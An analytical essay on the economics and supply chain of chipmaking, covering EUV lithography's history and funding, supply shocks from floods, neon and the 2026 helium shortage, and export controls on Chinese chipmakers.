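From 1998 to the 5 nm estimate, the cost of a fab doubled every five to six years, slower than Rock's law predicts. In 2003 the journalist Philip Ross pointed out that fabs should have cost $10 billion by then, but they cost about $2 billion. Machines had become faster instead, processing 40 to 50 wafers an hour, up from 20 in the early 1990s. A more expensive fab can still make cheaper transistors if it makes enough of them.

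That condition favours large firms. Suppose a company writes off a $20 billion fab over five years, at $4 billion a year. If the fab processes 30,000 wafers a month, the write-off comes to about $11,000 a wafer. A rival with a third of the orders would have to charge about $33,000 a wafer to recover the same investment, before paying for materials or staff.

Most firms could not meet that condition. Twenty manufacturers offered the 130 nm node of the early 2000s, but only five offered 22 or 20 nm in 2012. GlobalFoundries, an American contract chipmaker, stopped developing its 7 nm process in 2018. Only TSMC, Samsung and Intel now compete to sell the newest logic nodes in volume worldwide.

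Moore's law becomes more fragile as fewer firms sustain it. When Intel fell behind in the 2010s, TSMC could take over, but only three firms still make leading-edge chips, so losing one would leave few alternatives. The number of companies making lithography machines has fallen even further, and only one supplies the most advanced machines.

### Why chipmakers needed shorter wavelengths

Light blurs when it passes through very fine patterns, which limits how narrow a line it can print. For a dense pattern of lines, the narrowest width is roughly

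width = k × wavelength / NA

where NA, the numerical aperture, describes how wide an angle of light the optics collect. Engineers can lower k with better masks and coatings, but not below 0.25 in a single exposure.

When ASML started in 1984, the industry used light with a wavelength of 436 nanometres, according to *Making EUV*, the company's own history (Hofman, 2022). It then moved to 365 nanometres and later to deep ultraviolet light at 248 and 193 nanometres. The best deep ultraviolet machines put water between the lens and the wafer to reach an NA of 1.35. Their limit is 0.25 × 193 / 1.35, or about 36 nanometres. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, so even with an NA of 0.33 its limit is about 10 nanometres.

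EUV light is difficult to make and to direct. Inside the machine, a laser hits 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second, each about 30 micrometres wide. It strikes each droplet twice and turns the tin into a plasma 40 times as hot as the surface of the sun. The plasma gives off EUV light. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses.

Each mirror reflects at most about 70 percent of the light. After eleven reflections, including one from the mask, at most about 2 percent remains (0.7 to the eleventh power). The source must therefore be very bright, or each wafer takes too long to print. ASML needed 250 watts to print 125 wafers an hour, and reaching that power was among the hardest problems in the project.

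### From an unpopular idea to one supplier

Hiroo Kinoshita, an engineer at the Japanese telephone company NTT, made the first EUV images in the mid-1980s. He recalled in SPIE's *Hiroo Kinoshita* that his audience at a 1986 conference was "highly skeptical". According to *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024), Bell Labs proposed similar work to the US government that year, and the reviewers replied that silicon chips would never need features as small as 0.1 microns. Chipmakers went below that size within about two decades.

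Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, took up the idea of EUV lithography in 1988 through its research on laser fusion. Bell Labs then helped persuade the Department of Energy to pay for work at Livermore and at Sandia, another weapons laboratory. A national programme followed in 1994, but the department ended its funding a few years later in wider budget cuts.

Intel kept the research teams together with its own money and in 1997 led the creation of EUV LLC, a company that chipmakers owned jointly. Semiconductor Digest's *Industry funds DOE lithography development* (1997) reported that its first members were Intel, AMD and Motorola, and that it would pay the laboratories $250 million over three years, covering all of their EUV costs. The programme eventually ran for six years, according to Gwyn and Wurm's *EUV LLC* (2008). It produced a prototype machine and solved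 many of the main problems, although a Sematech task force had ranked EUV fourth among the candidate technologies in 1997.

American officials worried that the research would help Japanese toolmakers, and the government prevented EUV LLC from licensing its technology to them. ASML, a Dutch firm, joined in 1999 after promising to build an American factory, buy 55 percent of its components from American suppliers and share its European research. In 2001 it bought SVG Lithography, the last American maker of lithography machines. The former head of EUV LLC later wrote that excluding Japan had prevented strong competition in EUV.

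Japanese and European EUV programmes started in 1998 with direct support from the Japanese government and the European Commission. Canon gave up on EUV in 2009 and Nikon in 2011, as development costs kept rising. ASML was then the only company still developing it, and it was short of cash.

Jos Benschop, who started ASML's EUV programme in 1997, had expected volume production in 2006. ASML shipped prototypes that year, but the light source was far too weak, and the first products with EUV chips, Samsung phones, went on sale in 2019. The price of a machine also rose, from the $15 million to $20 million that toolmakers quoted in 2001 to $120 million for ASML's first preproduction model in 2010. By 2023 the reported price was $350 million, probably for the newest type, which has wider-angle optics.

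### Printing each layer several times

Chipmakers kept shrinking features during the delay by splitting one pattern between several exposures, a method called multiple patterning. If a fab needs lines 40 nanometres apart but its machine can print them only 80 nanometres apart, the fab can print and etch every second line, then coat the wafer again and print the lines in between. Two exposures double the density of lines, and four can quadruple it.

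Each extra exposure needs its own mask, more chemicals and more machine time, and its pattern must line up with the others to within a few nanometres. ASML estimates that a 7 nm chip takes nine lithography steps with EUV and 34 with deep ultraviolet. If every step ruined half a percent of the chips, nine steps would leave about 96 percent of them working and 34 would leave about 84 percent. ASML sells both kinds of machine and earns more from EUV, but the need for extra steps with deep ultraviolet is not in dispute.

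The delay of EUV lithography is some of the best evidence that Moore's law can survive a serious setback. The industry's most important new tool came 13 years late, yet TSMC began making 7 nm chips in volume in 2018 without it. The older machines remained useful for so long that the industry was under less pressure to finish EUV.

Multiple patterning was a costly substitute, though, and probably contributed to the slowdown in that decade. Intel blamed its late 10 nm node partly on the number of exposures the process needed. Repeated exposures become even less attractive at 5 nm and below, and TSMC, Samsung and Intel now all depend on EUV. In the 1990s the industry had at least four candidate technologies, so EUV's failure would not have been fatal, but by 2012 it had no comparable alternative ready.

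### Public and private money in EUV

In 2012 ASML asked its largest customers to fund research and buy its shares. The headline sums are misleading because they combine the two. Intel pledged €829 million for research and agreed to buy up to 15 percent of ASML, a total commitment of €3.3 billion (Intel, 2012). TSMC committed €276 million to research and €838 million for 5 percent of the shares. Samsung also committed €276 million to research, and paid €503 million for 3 percent of the shares (ASML, 2012).

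The three firms paid €3.85 billion for their shares, but ASML returned all of it to its other shareholders. Only the research pledges, €1.38 billion over five years, paid for development. Part of that was meant for machines for 450-millimetre wafers, which the industry never adopted.

| Source of money | Period | Amount | Public or private |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, for advanced lithography in general | 1991–2005 | about $1 billion | public |
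| Intel's internal research on EUV | approved 1992 | $200 million | private |
| EUV LLC payments to US laboratories | from 1997 | $250 million | private |
| Intel, TSMC and Samsung research pledges | from 2012 | €1.38 billion | private |
| ASML's own spending | from 1997 | billions | private |

The last row comes from Semiconductor Engineering's *The Evolution Of EUV*. The table omits the Department of Energy's early grants and the Japanese and European programmes, for which no comparable totals are available. Even so, private firms clearly paid for most of the work of turning EUV into a product.

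Public money mattered more than its share of spending suggests. It paid for Livermore's early work when few companies were interested, and EUV LLC could hire more than 100 experienced researchers because the government had spent decades building up weapons laboratories. ASML later drew on the same expertise. I-Connect007 reported that Livermore had simulated the tin plasma to help make ASML's light source more powerful.

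Private money was more dependable after the mid-1990s, but it relied heavily on one company's profits. World chip sales fell 32 percent after the dot-com crash of 2001, and research budgets shrank. Intel's personal computer business remained very profitable, so Intel could keep funding EUV and invested $20 million in Cymer, a struggling maker of light sources that ASML later bought. If the crash had hurt Intel as badly as other chipmakers, EUV might have arrived much later or not at all.

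### Who pays in the 2020s

Governments are again large funders of chipmaking, mostly to influence where companies build fabs. The American CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $39 billion in grants and other incentives for manufacturing and $11 billion for research. It also created a 25 percent tax credit for investment in chip plants, which Congress raised to 35 percent in 2025.

The tax credit may be worth more than the grants. TSMC's grant for Arizona is $6.6 billion, about 2.5 percent of what it now plans to spend there. A 35 percent credit on a single $20 billion fab would be worth $7 billion if all the spending qualified.

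The US government also took a stake in Intel in 2025, which insideHPC's *Taking on ASML* (2025) puts at $10 billion. Most of the money came from grants already awarded to Intel, which the government exchanged for shares. The exchange gave taxpayers part of any future profit but provided Intel with much less than $10 billion in new money.

American government support for EUV research is small beside the private effort. The Commerce Department is investing $150 million in xLight, a startup that wants to replace ASML's tin-droplet light source with a laser that uses an electron beam, and hopes to use it on wafers by 2028. IBS Electronics' *U.S. Finalizes $150M CHIPS Award for xLight to Advance Next-Generation EUV Lithography* reports that the award is final and that xLight's chairman, Pat Gelsinger, expects the laser to raise wafer output by 30 to 40 percent. Livermore is leading a separate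 four-year, $12 million project on a new laser for EUV, according to insideHPC's *LLNL to Lead Research on Advancing Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (2025).

ASML spent more than €3 billion on research in 2024, according to IO+'s *ASML once again the largest R&D investor in the Netherlands* (2025). The xLight award is about a twentieth of that. xLight also has to compete with a source that is still improving. In April 2025, ASML showed a 1,000-watt version, four times the power that made EUV practical. If xLight succeeded, however, the industry would have a second way to make EUV light.

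Other governments combine different kinds of support:

- The European Union's Chips Act of 2023 aims to raise €43 billion, a total that includes private investment as well as public aid.
- Japan had committed about ¥1.7 trillion by 2025 to Rapidus, a new company that plans to make 2 nm chips, and gives grants to TSMC's plant in Kumamoto.
- South Korea enlarged its support package to 33 trillion won in 2025, with cheap loans making up much of it.

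Rapidus is the most relevant of these to Moore's law, because it could add a fourth firm at the leading edge. The rest mainly affect which countries have fabs.

Customers pay for most of the progress, and much of their demand now comes from AI. High-performance computing, the category that includes AI processors, accounted for more than half of TSMC's sales in 2024 and 2025. Those sales help pay for its new fabs. Shilov (2026) calls the company's current building programme "unprecedented" in *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*.

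The dependence on AI creates a risk that the industry avoided in 2001, when Intel's profits from personal computers kept EUV development going through a slump that hurt most other chipmakers. TSMC, the memory makers and ASML now all earn heavily from the AI boom. If AI companies cut their orders sharply, they would all lose income at once, while the next fabs would still cost $20 billion or more each.

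## Floods, neon and helium: shocks to the supply chain

A slump in AI spending would take away chipmakers' customers, but they can also lose their suppliers. Floods in Thailand stopped much of the world's hard-disk production in 2011, the Russian invasion of Ukraine cut off about half of the purified neon for chipmaking lasers in 2022, and the Iran war has kept most of Qatar's helium off the market since March 2026. All three pushed prices up sharply. Their effect on the long-term trend depends on whether they interrupted production or slowed the development of better products.

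### Lost output and lost development

A shock to output stops a factory from making existing chips. A fab that closes for a month loses about 8 percent of its annual output, and it makes the same chips when it reopens. A shock to development slows work on the next node, so later chips are worse than they would have been. Progress may return to its old pace after a single delay, or it may continue more slowly.

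A slower pace does more damage in the long run than a one-time delay. TSMC's plans imply that logic density will grow by about 8 percent a year. If a shock cut that to 6 percent, the best chips would be about 17 percent less dense after ten years than at the planned pace, and the gap would keep widening. A one-year delay would leave a constant gap of about 7 percent, which the slower pace would exceed after about four years.

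If a shock to output lasts long enough, it can also disrupt development. Sales pay for research, and engineers working on a new node process test wafers with the same gases and machines as the production lines. At the leading edge, research and production also share a location. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that the company starts each new node in Taiwan because production there has to work closely with research. The harm might take years to appear. Wei said in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that it now takes five to seven years to develop a technology such as A14, build the capacity and bring it to high volume.

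### The Thai floods and hard disks

Hard disks store data magnetically rather than on chips, but their cost per gigabyte had fallen for decades at a rate comparable to that of chips. In October 2011, when Thailand made roughly two-fifths of the world's hard disks, floods covered several industrial estates north of Bangkok. They swamped factories belonging to Western Digital, one of the two largest makers, and to Nidec, which supplied most of the motors that spin the disks. Seagate, the other large maker, kept its Thai plants dry but ran short of parts.

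World shipments of hard disks fell by about 30 percent between the third and fourth quarters of 2011. Western Digital's shipments halved, from about 58 million disks to 28.5 million, while its average price rose from about $46 to $69. The retail price of some popular models doubled within weeks.

By the middle of 2012, factories were making nearly as many disks as before the flood, but the price of a gigabyte took about two years to return to its earlier level. Buyers were rebuilding their stocks, and some large customers had signed long contracts at the higher prices. The number of makers also fell to three when Western Digital bought Hitachi's disk business and Seagate bought Samsung's. The companies had agreed to both deals several months before the flood and closed them soon after it.

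After 2011 the cost of a gigabyte of disk storage fell much more slowly than before. People disagree about whether the flood caused the slowdown or the technology was slowing anyway. Suppose the price had been falling 30 percent a year and the flood froze it for two years. It would then be about twice as high as on its old path, and it would stay twice as high if the old rate of decline returned. If it instead fell by only 10 percent a year, it would be about seven times as high after another five years. The real gap kept widening, so a temporary loss of factories cannot be the whole explanation.

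Growth in disk density had also slowed before the flood. Engineers sometimes call the growth in the number of bits that fit on a given area of disk Kryder's law, after Mark Kryder, a former head of technology at Seagate. Density roughly doubled every year around the turn of the century. For much of the 2000s it grew by about 40 percent a year, which doubles capacity roughly every two years. The most a standard desktop platter could hold went from 500 gigabytes in early 2009 to a terabyte in late 2011, a doubling time closer to three years. The next doubling, to two terabytes, took about nine years.

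Physics accounts for much of that. Each bit occupies a patch of tiny magnetic grains. If engineers make the grains smaller, ordinary heat can flip them and erase the data. A material that holds its magnetism more firmly resists this, but the recording head is then too weak to write on it. Seagate spent two decades developing disks that heat each spot with a laser while writing, and began selling them in volume only around 2024. The flooding of assembly plants near Bangkok contributed little to that delay.

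The flood therefore caused the price jump and probably most of the two bad years after it. The mergers may have kept prices somewhat higher for longer. The slowdown that followed seems to have come mainly from a failure to develop denser disks on time, which would have happened without the flood.

### Neon from Ukraine

Deep ultraviolet lithography machines get their light from a gas laser. An electric discharge makes argon or krypton combine with fluorine, and the short-lived molecules give off ultraviolet light as they break apart. More than nine-tenths of the gas in the laser is neon, which passes energy to the other gases through collisions. EUV machines do not need neon for their light, but fabs still print many layers of even the most advanced chips with deep ultraviolet.

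Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, two Ukrainian firms, Ingas in Mariupol and Cryoin in Odesa, purified about half of the world's neon for chipmaking. Much of their raw gas came from Russian steelworks, which collect neon as a by-product of separating oxygen from air. Both firms stopped production when the war reached them. Mariupol was soon in ruins, so Ingas could not expect to restart soon.

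Spot prices for neon rose many times over in the first half of 2022, particularly in Asia, and had fallen most of the way back by 2023. No major chipmaker reported stopping production for lack of neon. Stocks covered the first weeks or months, and the industry was better prepared because neon prices had also jumped after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, which led laser makers to change their machines to use less of the gas. Fabs can also clean and reuse neon, because the laser contaminates the gas without consuming it. A fab that starts reusing half of its neon can keep running at full speed on half of its usual deliveries.

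Other producers filled the rest of the gap. Air contains a small amount of neon, so any country with large air-separation plants can collect it. Chinese plants raised their output, and the South Korean steelmaker POSCO had begun producing neon shortly before the invasion. By October 2022, SK Hynix got about 40 percent of its neon from South Korea.

TSMC's 3 nm node went into volume production at the end of 2022, as the company had planned before the war in Ukraine. The neon shortage had no visible lasting effect on the pace of new nodes or the cost of a chip. It was brief, and the industry could use less neon, store it and produce it elsewhere.

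### Helium from Qatar

Helium is harder to replace. Chipmakers etch and coat wafers in vacuum chambers, where a wafer touches its holder at only a few points and would overheat without a thin layer of helium behind it to carry the heat away. Fabs also use helium to carry reactive chemicals into the chamber and to find leaks, because its atoms slip through tiny gaps. Air contains too little helium to be worth extracting, so nearly all the supply comes from a few natural gas fields.

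Qatar produced about 63 million of the world's 190 million cubic metres of helium in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat*. It collects the helium while making liquefied natural gas at a single site, Ras Laffan. Iranian drones struck the site soon after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in late February 2026, and production stopped on 2 March. The war also closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which Qatar ships nearly all of its helium.

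The closed strait accounts for most of the loss. Qatar said the strikes had cut its yearly helium exports by 14 percent and that repairs would take up to five years, according to *Iran War Chokes Off Helium Supply Critical for AI*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted in the Hindustan Times. Qatar supplies a third of the world's helium, so the damage amounts to less than 5 percent of world supply. The rest of Qatar's helium could return once ships can pass safely and the gas plants restart.

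That has not happened yet. Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) reported in November that about 30 percent of the world's helium supply was still cut off. By September, oil shipments through the strait had recovered to about 80 percent of their pre-war level, but Qatar's LNG exports were still below a quarter of theirs, according to Cyprus Mail's *Qatar LNG exports remain severely disrupted despite recovery in Gulf oil shipments* (2026). A third of those LNG exports went to Kuwait, which is inside the Gulf. Helium production depends on LNG production, so it cannot recover much sooner. Cabral's *QatarEnergy's damaged facilities to be back online ahead of schedule* (2026) reported that Qatar's energy minister said in December that the damaged LNG units would restart by mid-2029, which he described as ahead of schedule.

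The main chipmaking countries of East Asia relied heavily on Qatar for helium. South Korea bought 64.7 percent of its imported helium there in 2025. *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Taiwan's chipmakers got nearly 88 percent of their imported rare gases, the customs category that includes helium, from Qatar that year, up from 46 percent four years earlier. According to Tom's Hardware's *Qatar helium shutdown puts chip supply chain on a two-week clock*, the shortages of 2022 had prompted South Korea to look for other suppliers of neon and helium and to produce more of both at home. This worked for neon, but four years later both countries still depended on one distant gas plant for helium.

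### Stocks, prices and rationing

Chipmakers cannot keep a large reserve of liquid helium, because it slowly warms and boils away. Most shipping containers hold it for 35 to 48 days before losses become serious, and one consultant put the limit for chipmakers at about six weeks of supply. Krugel (2026) reported in *Helium demand balloons as Mideast supplies deflate* that a Taiwanese researcher thought TSMC had enough for several months, while a specialist at a Canadian foundation said that large Asian chipmakers tend to keep little in reserve.

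Six weeks of helium stock would have run out in April. The fabs kept going because they found new supplies and reused more of the helium they had. Hutcheson, an industry analyst at TechInsights, compared the main companies in mid-May, ten weeks into the shortage (*The Iran War's Helium disconnect update*, 2026).

| Company | Protection against the shortage | Effect reported by mid-May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
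| TSMC | several suppliers, large stocks, recovers 80–90% of its helium | none expected in the near term |
| Samsung | limited stocks, some American supply, expanding its recycling | none apparent |
| SK Hynix | limited stocks, some American supply | none apparent |
| Intel | mostly American helium | none |
| GlobalFoundries | secured extra supplies early in 2026 | about 0.5 points of profit margin a quarter |

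A fab that raises its helium recovery from 80 to 90 percent halves its purchases, from 20 units to 10 for every 100 it uses. SK Hynix disputes that its stocks were small, and said in March that it had enough helium and that there was "almost no chance" of an effect.

Most of the new supply came from the United States. American helium exports rose 70 percent after the war began, according to census data in CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think*. In *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*, Wang (2026) used customs data to show that by July Taiwan and other chipmaking countries in East Asia were importing more of their noble gases from the United States than from anywhere else. Part of the increase cannot last, because suppliers are also emptying their reserves in underground salt caverns.

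Other exporters made matters worse. Russia restricted its helium exports to meet its own military needs, and China temporarily banned exports in July. China produces little helium but helps refine it, according to Business Today's *China's helium export ban rattles semiconductor supply chain*.

Spot prices for helium had more than doubled by late March and tripled by October. Most buyers have long-term contracts, so many of them faced rationing. Airgas, an American gas supplier, invoked force majeure, a clause that excuses a supplier from its contract in an emergency. It told one customer to expect no more than half of its normal monthly helium and added a surcharge. A research laboratory at the University of Chicago was also offered half the helium it had used the previous year, according to CBS News' *Helium in short supply as Iran war continues, with spot prices tripling*. Its staff had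 to consider which magnets to sacrifice, since a magnet that runs out of liquid helium can break.

New sources will take years to develop. A company in Minnesota has found gas rich in helium but still has to build the plant and the transport. Another firm plans a processing plant in Wyoming, and Canadian explorers want more government support before they expand. Marketplace's *Helium is back on the U.S. list of 'critical materials'* (2026) reported that the US Department of Energy put helium back on its list of critical materials in October, two years after the government sold its own helium reserve.

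### Why chipmakers could outbid other buyers

Helium is a tiny part of the cost of a chip, but a fab cannot run without it, so a chipmaker will pay almost any price for it. Balloon sellers, by contrast, lose customers as soon as the price rises, because helium is their main ingredient.

Danish Faruqui, who runs the consultancy Fab Economics, told Business Today that helium use per wafer had risen from 8–10 litres at the 45 nm node to about 240 litres at 2 nm. The article gives these as litres of liquid, which can hardly be right. Since 240 litres of liquid makes about 180 cubic metres of gas, world output would cover only about a million wafers a year, fewer than Taiwan's advanced logic plants can process in two months. The figures make sense as litres of gas, in which case Airgas's surcharge of $13.50 per hundred cubic feet adds a little over a dollar to a 2 nm wafer. Depreciation on a new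 $20 billion fab can come to about $11,000 a wafer. The same surcharge would add about $350 each time a laboratory poured 100 litres of liquid helium into a magnet.

Chipmakers with high profit margins can absorb a large rise in the price of helium. If helium made up half a percent of a chip's selling price and then tripled in cost, a chipmaker with TSMC's gross margin of about 66 percent would still have a margin of about 65 percent. It would lose far more if a shortage left a fab idle, because it would still have to pay for the building and machines.

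Gas suppliers ration scarce helium as well as raising its price, and consultants expected them to put chipmakers and medical scanners first and party balloons last. Chipmakers are large, steady customers, so suppliers have commercial reasons to favor them. The laboratory in Chicago therefore lost its supply partly because of rationing, not only because others could pay more.

Priority protects chipmakers from a helium shortage only if the remaining supply covers their needs. Estimates of the chip industry's share of world use run from 10 to 20 percent. If a third of supply disappears and chipmakers keep everything they need, all other users together have to cut back by roughly 40 percent, before counting extra output or reserves, which is painful but possible. If chipmakers used most of the world's helium, outbidding other users could not have protected them.

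Paying more also cannot immediately produce helium of the right purity. Chipmakers in Asia had traditionally approved only two sources, Qatar and Exxon's plant in Wyoming, and they will not risk wafers on untested gas. Losing both sources would have been much more dangerous than losing one. Chipmakers have even less room to bid for EUV machines. ASML, the only maker, sells them only to chipmakers, so there are no buyers from other industries to outbid, as there are with helium, where chipmakers can outbid balloon sellers. A long stoppage at ASML would delay new nodes as well as new capacity.

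### No known cut at the leading edge

No leading-edge fab is known to have cut output or delayed a node because of the helium shortage. Hutcheson found no measurable effect on chip sales or production by mid-May. In November a chemist who follows the helium market told Marketplace that she had not heard of any company shutting a plant.

The early warnings were much more pessimistic. In March Tom's Hardware wrote that fabs would feel the loss within weeks, and a supply-chain consultant told Reuters' *Helium Shortage Has Started Impacting Tech Supply Chains, Execs Say* (2026) that chipmakers might have to slow or stop production. The closest confirmed cases are smaller disruptions. VAT, a Swiss firm that makes components for chipmaking equipment, said in March that the shortage was already affecting its production. Polar Semiconductor, a Minnesota company that makes chips for cars and data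 centres on older processes, said that one of its three suppliers was rationing its helium. Neither company makes leading-edge chips, and Polar still planned to double its capacity.

TSMC's sales rose from $40.2 billion in the second quarter to a record $46.7 billion in the third, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high*. Sales could have risen even if output fell, because a company short of helium could make fewer wafers and reserve them for expensive AI chips, as a Bloomberg analyst had predicted chipmakers might. But TSMC also reported that its plants ran closer to full capacity in the second quarter than in the first. Its newest node, N2, probably uses more helium per wafer than any earlier TSMC node, yet N2 chips grew from 3 to 8 percent of sales between the second and third quarters, so revenue from them roughly tripled during the shortage.

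Electricity was potentially a bigger problem than helium, because Taiwan's power stations burn imported LNG and a fab cannot store weeks of power. In April TSMC said the government had secured enough LNG to last until at least May and was looking for more. Asian LNG prices had nearly tripled from their pre-war level by late September, but TSMC still had enough power to produce a record quarter.

There are no signs so far that the shortage has slowed development. In July TSMC said that A14 was on track for volume production in 2028 and that customers were finishing their A14 designs ahead of schedule. The company also raised its 2026 investment budget from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion, so it still had money for the next nodes. Luckily for TSMC, the shortage came during an AI boom, when customers were buying every advanced chip it could make.

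A longer closure of the strait would test this further. Stocks in the salt caverns are finite, and American producers cannot replace Qatar's supply indefinitely. Because new nodes take so long to develop, any harm to work on the nodes after A14 might not be visible until around 2030. Trial production of A14 in 2027 will give earlier evidence.

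## Export controls on China since 2019

Since 2019 the United States, the Netherlands and Japan have deliberately made it harder for Chinese firms to buy advanced chips and the machines that make them, whereas the helium shortage was a side effect of a war. These controls are the first sustained effort of this kind since CoCom's embargo on the Soviet bloc. They were aimed at one country, and TSMC kept introducing new nodes in the meantime, so they are evidence only of how chipmaking advances in China when other governments try to hold it back.

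China is in some ways a better test of an embargo than the Soviet Union was. It has a huge civilian market, competing firms, and fabs full of foreign machines bought before the rules tightened. If Chinese chips still fall behind, the controls are a more likely cause than the embargo was in the Soviet case.

### The measures, 2018 to 2026

The block on EUV machines came first. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, ordered one from ASML in 2018. That year the American government began pressing the Dutch to stop such sales, according to TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*. The Dutch government never let ASML deliver the machine.

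In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, on its Entity List, which bars American firms from supplying a company without a licence. Huawei could still buy chips from TSMC, so in 2020 the department extended the licence requirement to chips that foreign firms make for Huawei with American tools or software. Every advanced fab uses such tools. Huawei had been one of TSMC's largest customers and, with Apple, one of the first two on its 5 nm node (STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner, *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, 2026). TSMC stopped supplying Huawei late in 2020, and the department added SMIC to the list that December.

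On 7 October 2022 the department extended its controls from individual companies to all of China. It required licences for exports of the most powerful AI chips, and for American equipment going to Chinese fabs that make advanced memory chips or logic chips of the 16 and 14 nm generation or newer.

The limit for AI chips depends on total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the number of trillions of calculations a chip does each second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it uses. Nvidia's H100 does about 990 trillion calculations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800, more than three times the limit of 4,800. The 2022 rules also set a condition on how fast chips exchanged data with one another, and Nvidia made versions for China with slower links. The department dropped that condition in October 2023.

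The Netherlands and Japan introduced their own export controls in 2023. Japan began requiring licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment in July. In September the Dutch began requiring them for ASML's more advanced immersion machines, which project deep ultraviolet light through water, and a year later they added two older models. In December 2024 the United States restricted exports of the stacked memory that AI processors need and added about 140 more companies to its Entity List.

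The Trump administration both tightened and loosened the controls. In April 2025 it stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a weaker chip designed to meet the export limits, and in July it reversed that decision. That spring it also restricted chip-design software, then lifted the new restrictions within two months in a trade deal over rare earths, metals whose supply China dominates. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the much stronger H200 in return for a share of the proceeds. Those shipments had halted by late November 2026, according to *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

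The newest rule, of 16 November 2026, covers computing that Chinese firms rent abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million TPP, about 760 H100s. Exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need licences too, because American officials suspect that chips reach China through them. The rule also formally repealed Biden-era country quotas that the government had already stopped enforcing. China's foreign ministry called the restrictions economic coercion and promised countermeasures, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026).

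The rule also tightened the conditions under which foundries may make advanced chips for Chinese designers. Within days, TSMC and Samsung had suspended some deliveries, including phone chips, while they applied for licences, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Exame's *TSMC e Samsung suspendem entregas à China* (2026). So until late 2026, Chinese designers not on the Entity List had a good deal of access to the world's best fabs.

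### Three versions of 7 nanometres

By 2022, SMIC was shipping chips made on its first 7 nm process, N+1. A second version, N+2, appeared in August 2023 in Huawei's Kirin 9000S phone processor. According to heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology*, N+2 is reportedly a close copy of TSMC's N7. The third version, N+3, arrived in the Kirin 9030 in late 2025. SMIC publishes little about these processes, so the best evidence comes from teardowns, in which analysts cut chips open and measure them.

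The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC's N+3 process holds 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with 107.7 million for TSMC's N6, an improved 7 nm process that uses EUV. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) found N+3 "significantly less scaled" than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. SemiAnalysis and TechInsights compete for the same customers, so their rough agreement on where N+3 stands is some evidence that they are right.

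The finest wires on N+3 repeat every 32.5 nanometres, far closer than an immersion machine can print in one exposure. SMIC appears to start with lines every 130 nanometres, four times as far apart. Engineers coat both sides of each line with a thin film and then remove the line, which leaves two finer lines. Repeating the process leaves four. TSMC needs to double the lines only once for the equivalent layer of N6.

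SMIC also made N+3 about 22 percent denser than N+2 by shrinking its standard cells, the blocks from which designers assemble logic. It cut the cells' height from 252 nanometres to 228 and the spacing between transistor gates from 63 to 57.

The Kirin 9030 Pro is less competitive than its density suggests. It performs about as well as leading Android phones from three years earlier and uses far more power. Apple's small efficiency core does 20 percent more work at 1 watt than Huawei's largest core does at 4.5 watts, or more than five times as much work for the same energy. STEEL Team and colleagues attribute the gap to both the older process and Huawei's core designs, so SMIC is responsible for only part of it.

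SMIC's progress also depends on foreign equipment. Huawei said in September 2026 that its newest phone processor had no American components, but SMIC still relies on ASML machines and on American tools it bought before October 2022 (Amir 2026, *Huawei says its new smartphone chip is entirely free of any US-made*).

### Yields and costs

SMIC's yields are not publicly known. Unnamed sources told the press in early 2025 that about 40 percent of Huawei's AI processors worked, up from 20 percent a year earlier. AI processors tend to have lower yields than smaller chips because a large die is more likely to contain a defect. At a 40 percent yield, each working chip costs twice as much to make as at 80 percent, before counting the extra processing steps.

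An unnamed industry expert told The Insider that chips of the 5 to 7 nm class cost several times as much to make without EUV lithography as with it (*Китай впервые начал серийное производство отечественных DUV-литографов, поставку которых запрещают США*). The size of the increase is one person's estimate, but there is no dispute that making these chips without EUV costs more.

SMIC can still sell these chips because many customers have no other supplier. Its quarterly revenue passed $3 billion for the first time in the second quarter of 2026, and its fabs ran at 93.7 percent of capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (2026). These figures come from the company's published accounts and are fairly reliable, but they provide little information about leading-edge chips. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, told analysts the surge came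 mostly from chips other than processors, such as parts that manage power in AI data centres.

### A second layer of silicon

The Kirin 9050 Pro, Huawei's autumn 2026 phone processor, stacks two dies, one for computation and one for fast memory, and uses short vertical links in place of long wires across the chip. Huawei says this raised transistor density from about 155 million to 238 million per square millimetre, a gain as large as it had made in three years of ordinary shrinking.

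That figure counts the transistors on both dies but the area of only one. Die photographs in IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology site, show two equal dies of about 121 square millimetres. Using the area of both dies reduces the density from 238 million to 119 million, which is below Huawei's baseline of 155 million for the previous chip. That baseline is well above the 113 million that the teardown found, so the company must count differently.

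The same method also makes the chips of Huawei's rivals look much denser. STEEL Team and colleagues apply it to an AMD processor that stacks a TSMC N2 die on a die made with N3P, a 3 nm process. They get 460 million transistors per square millimetre in 2026, compared with 295 million in Huawei's plan for 2031.

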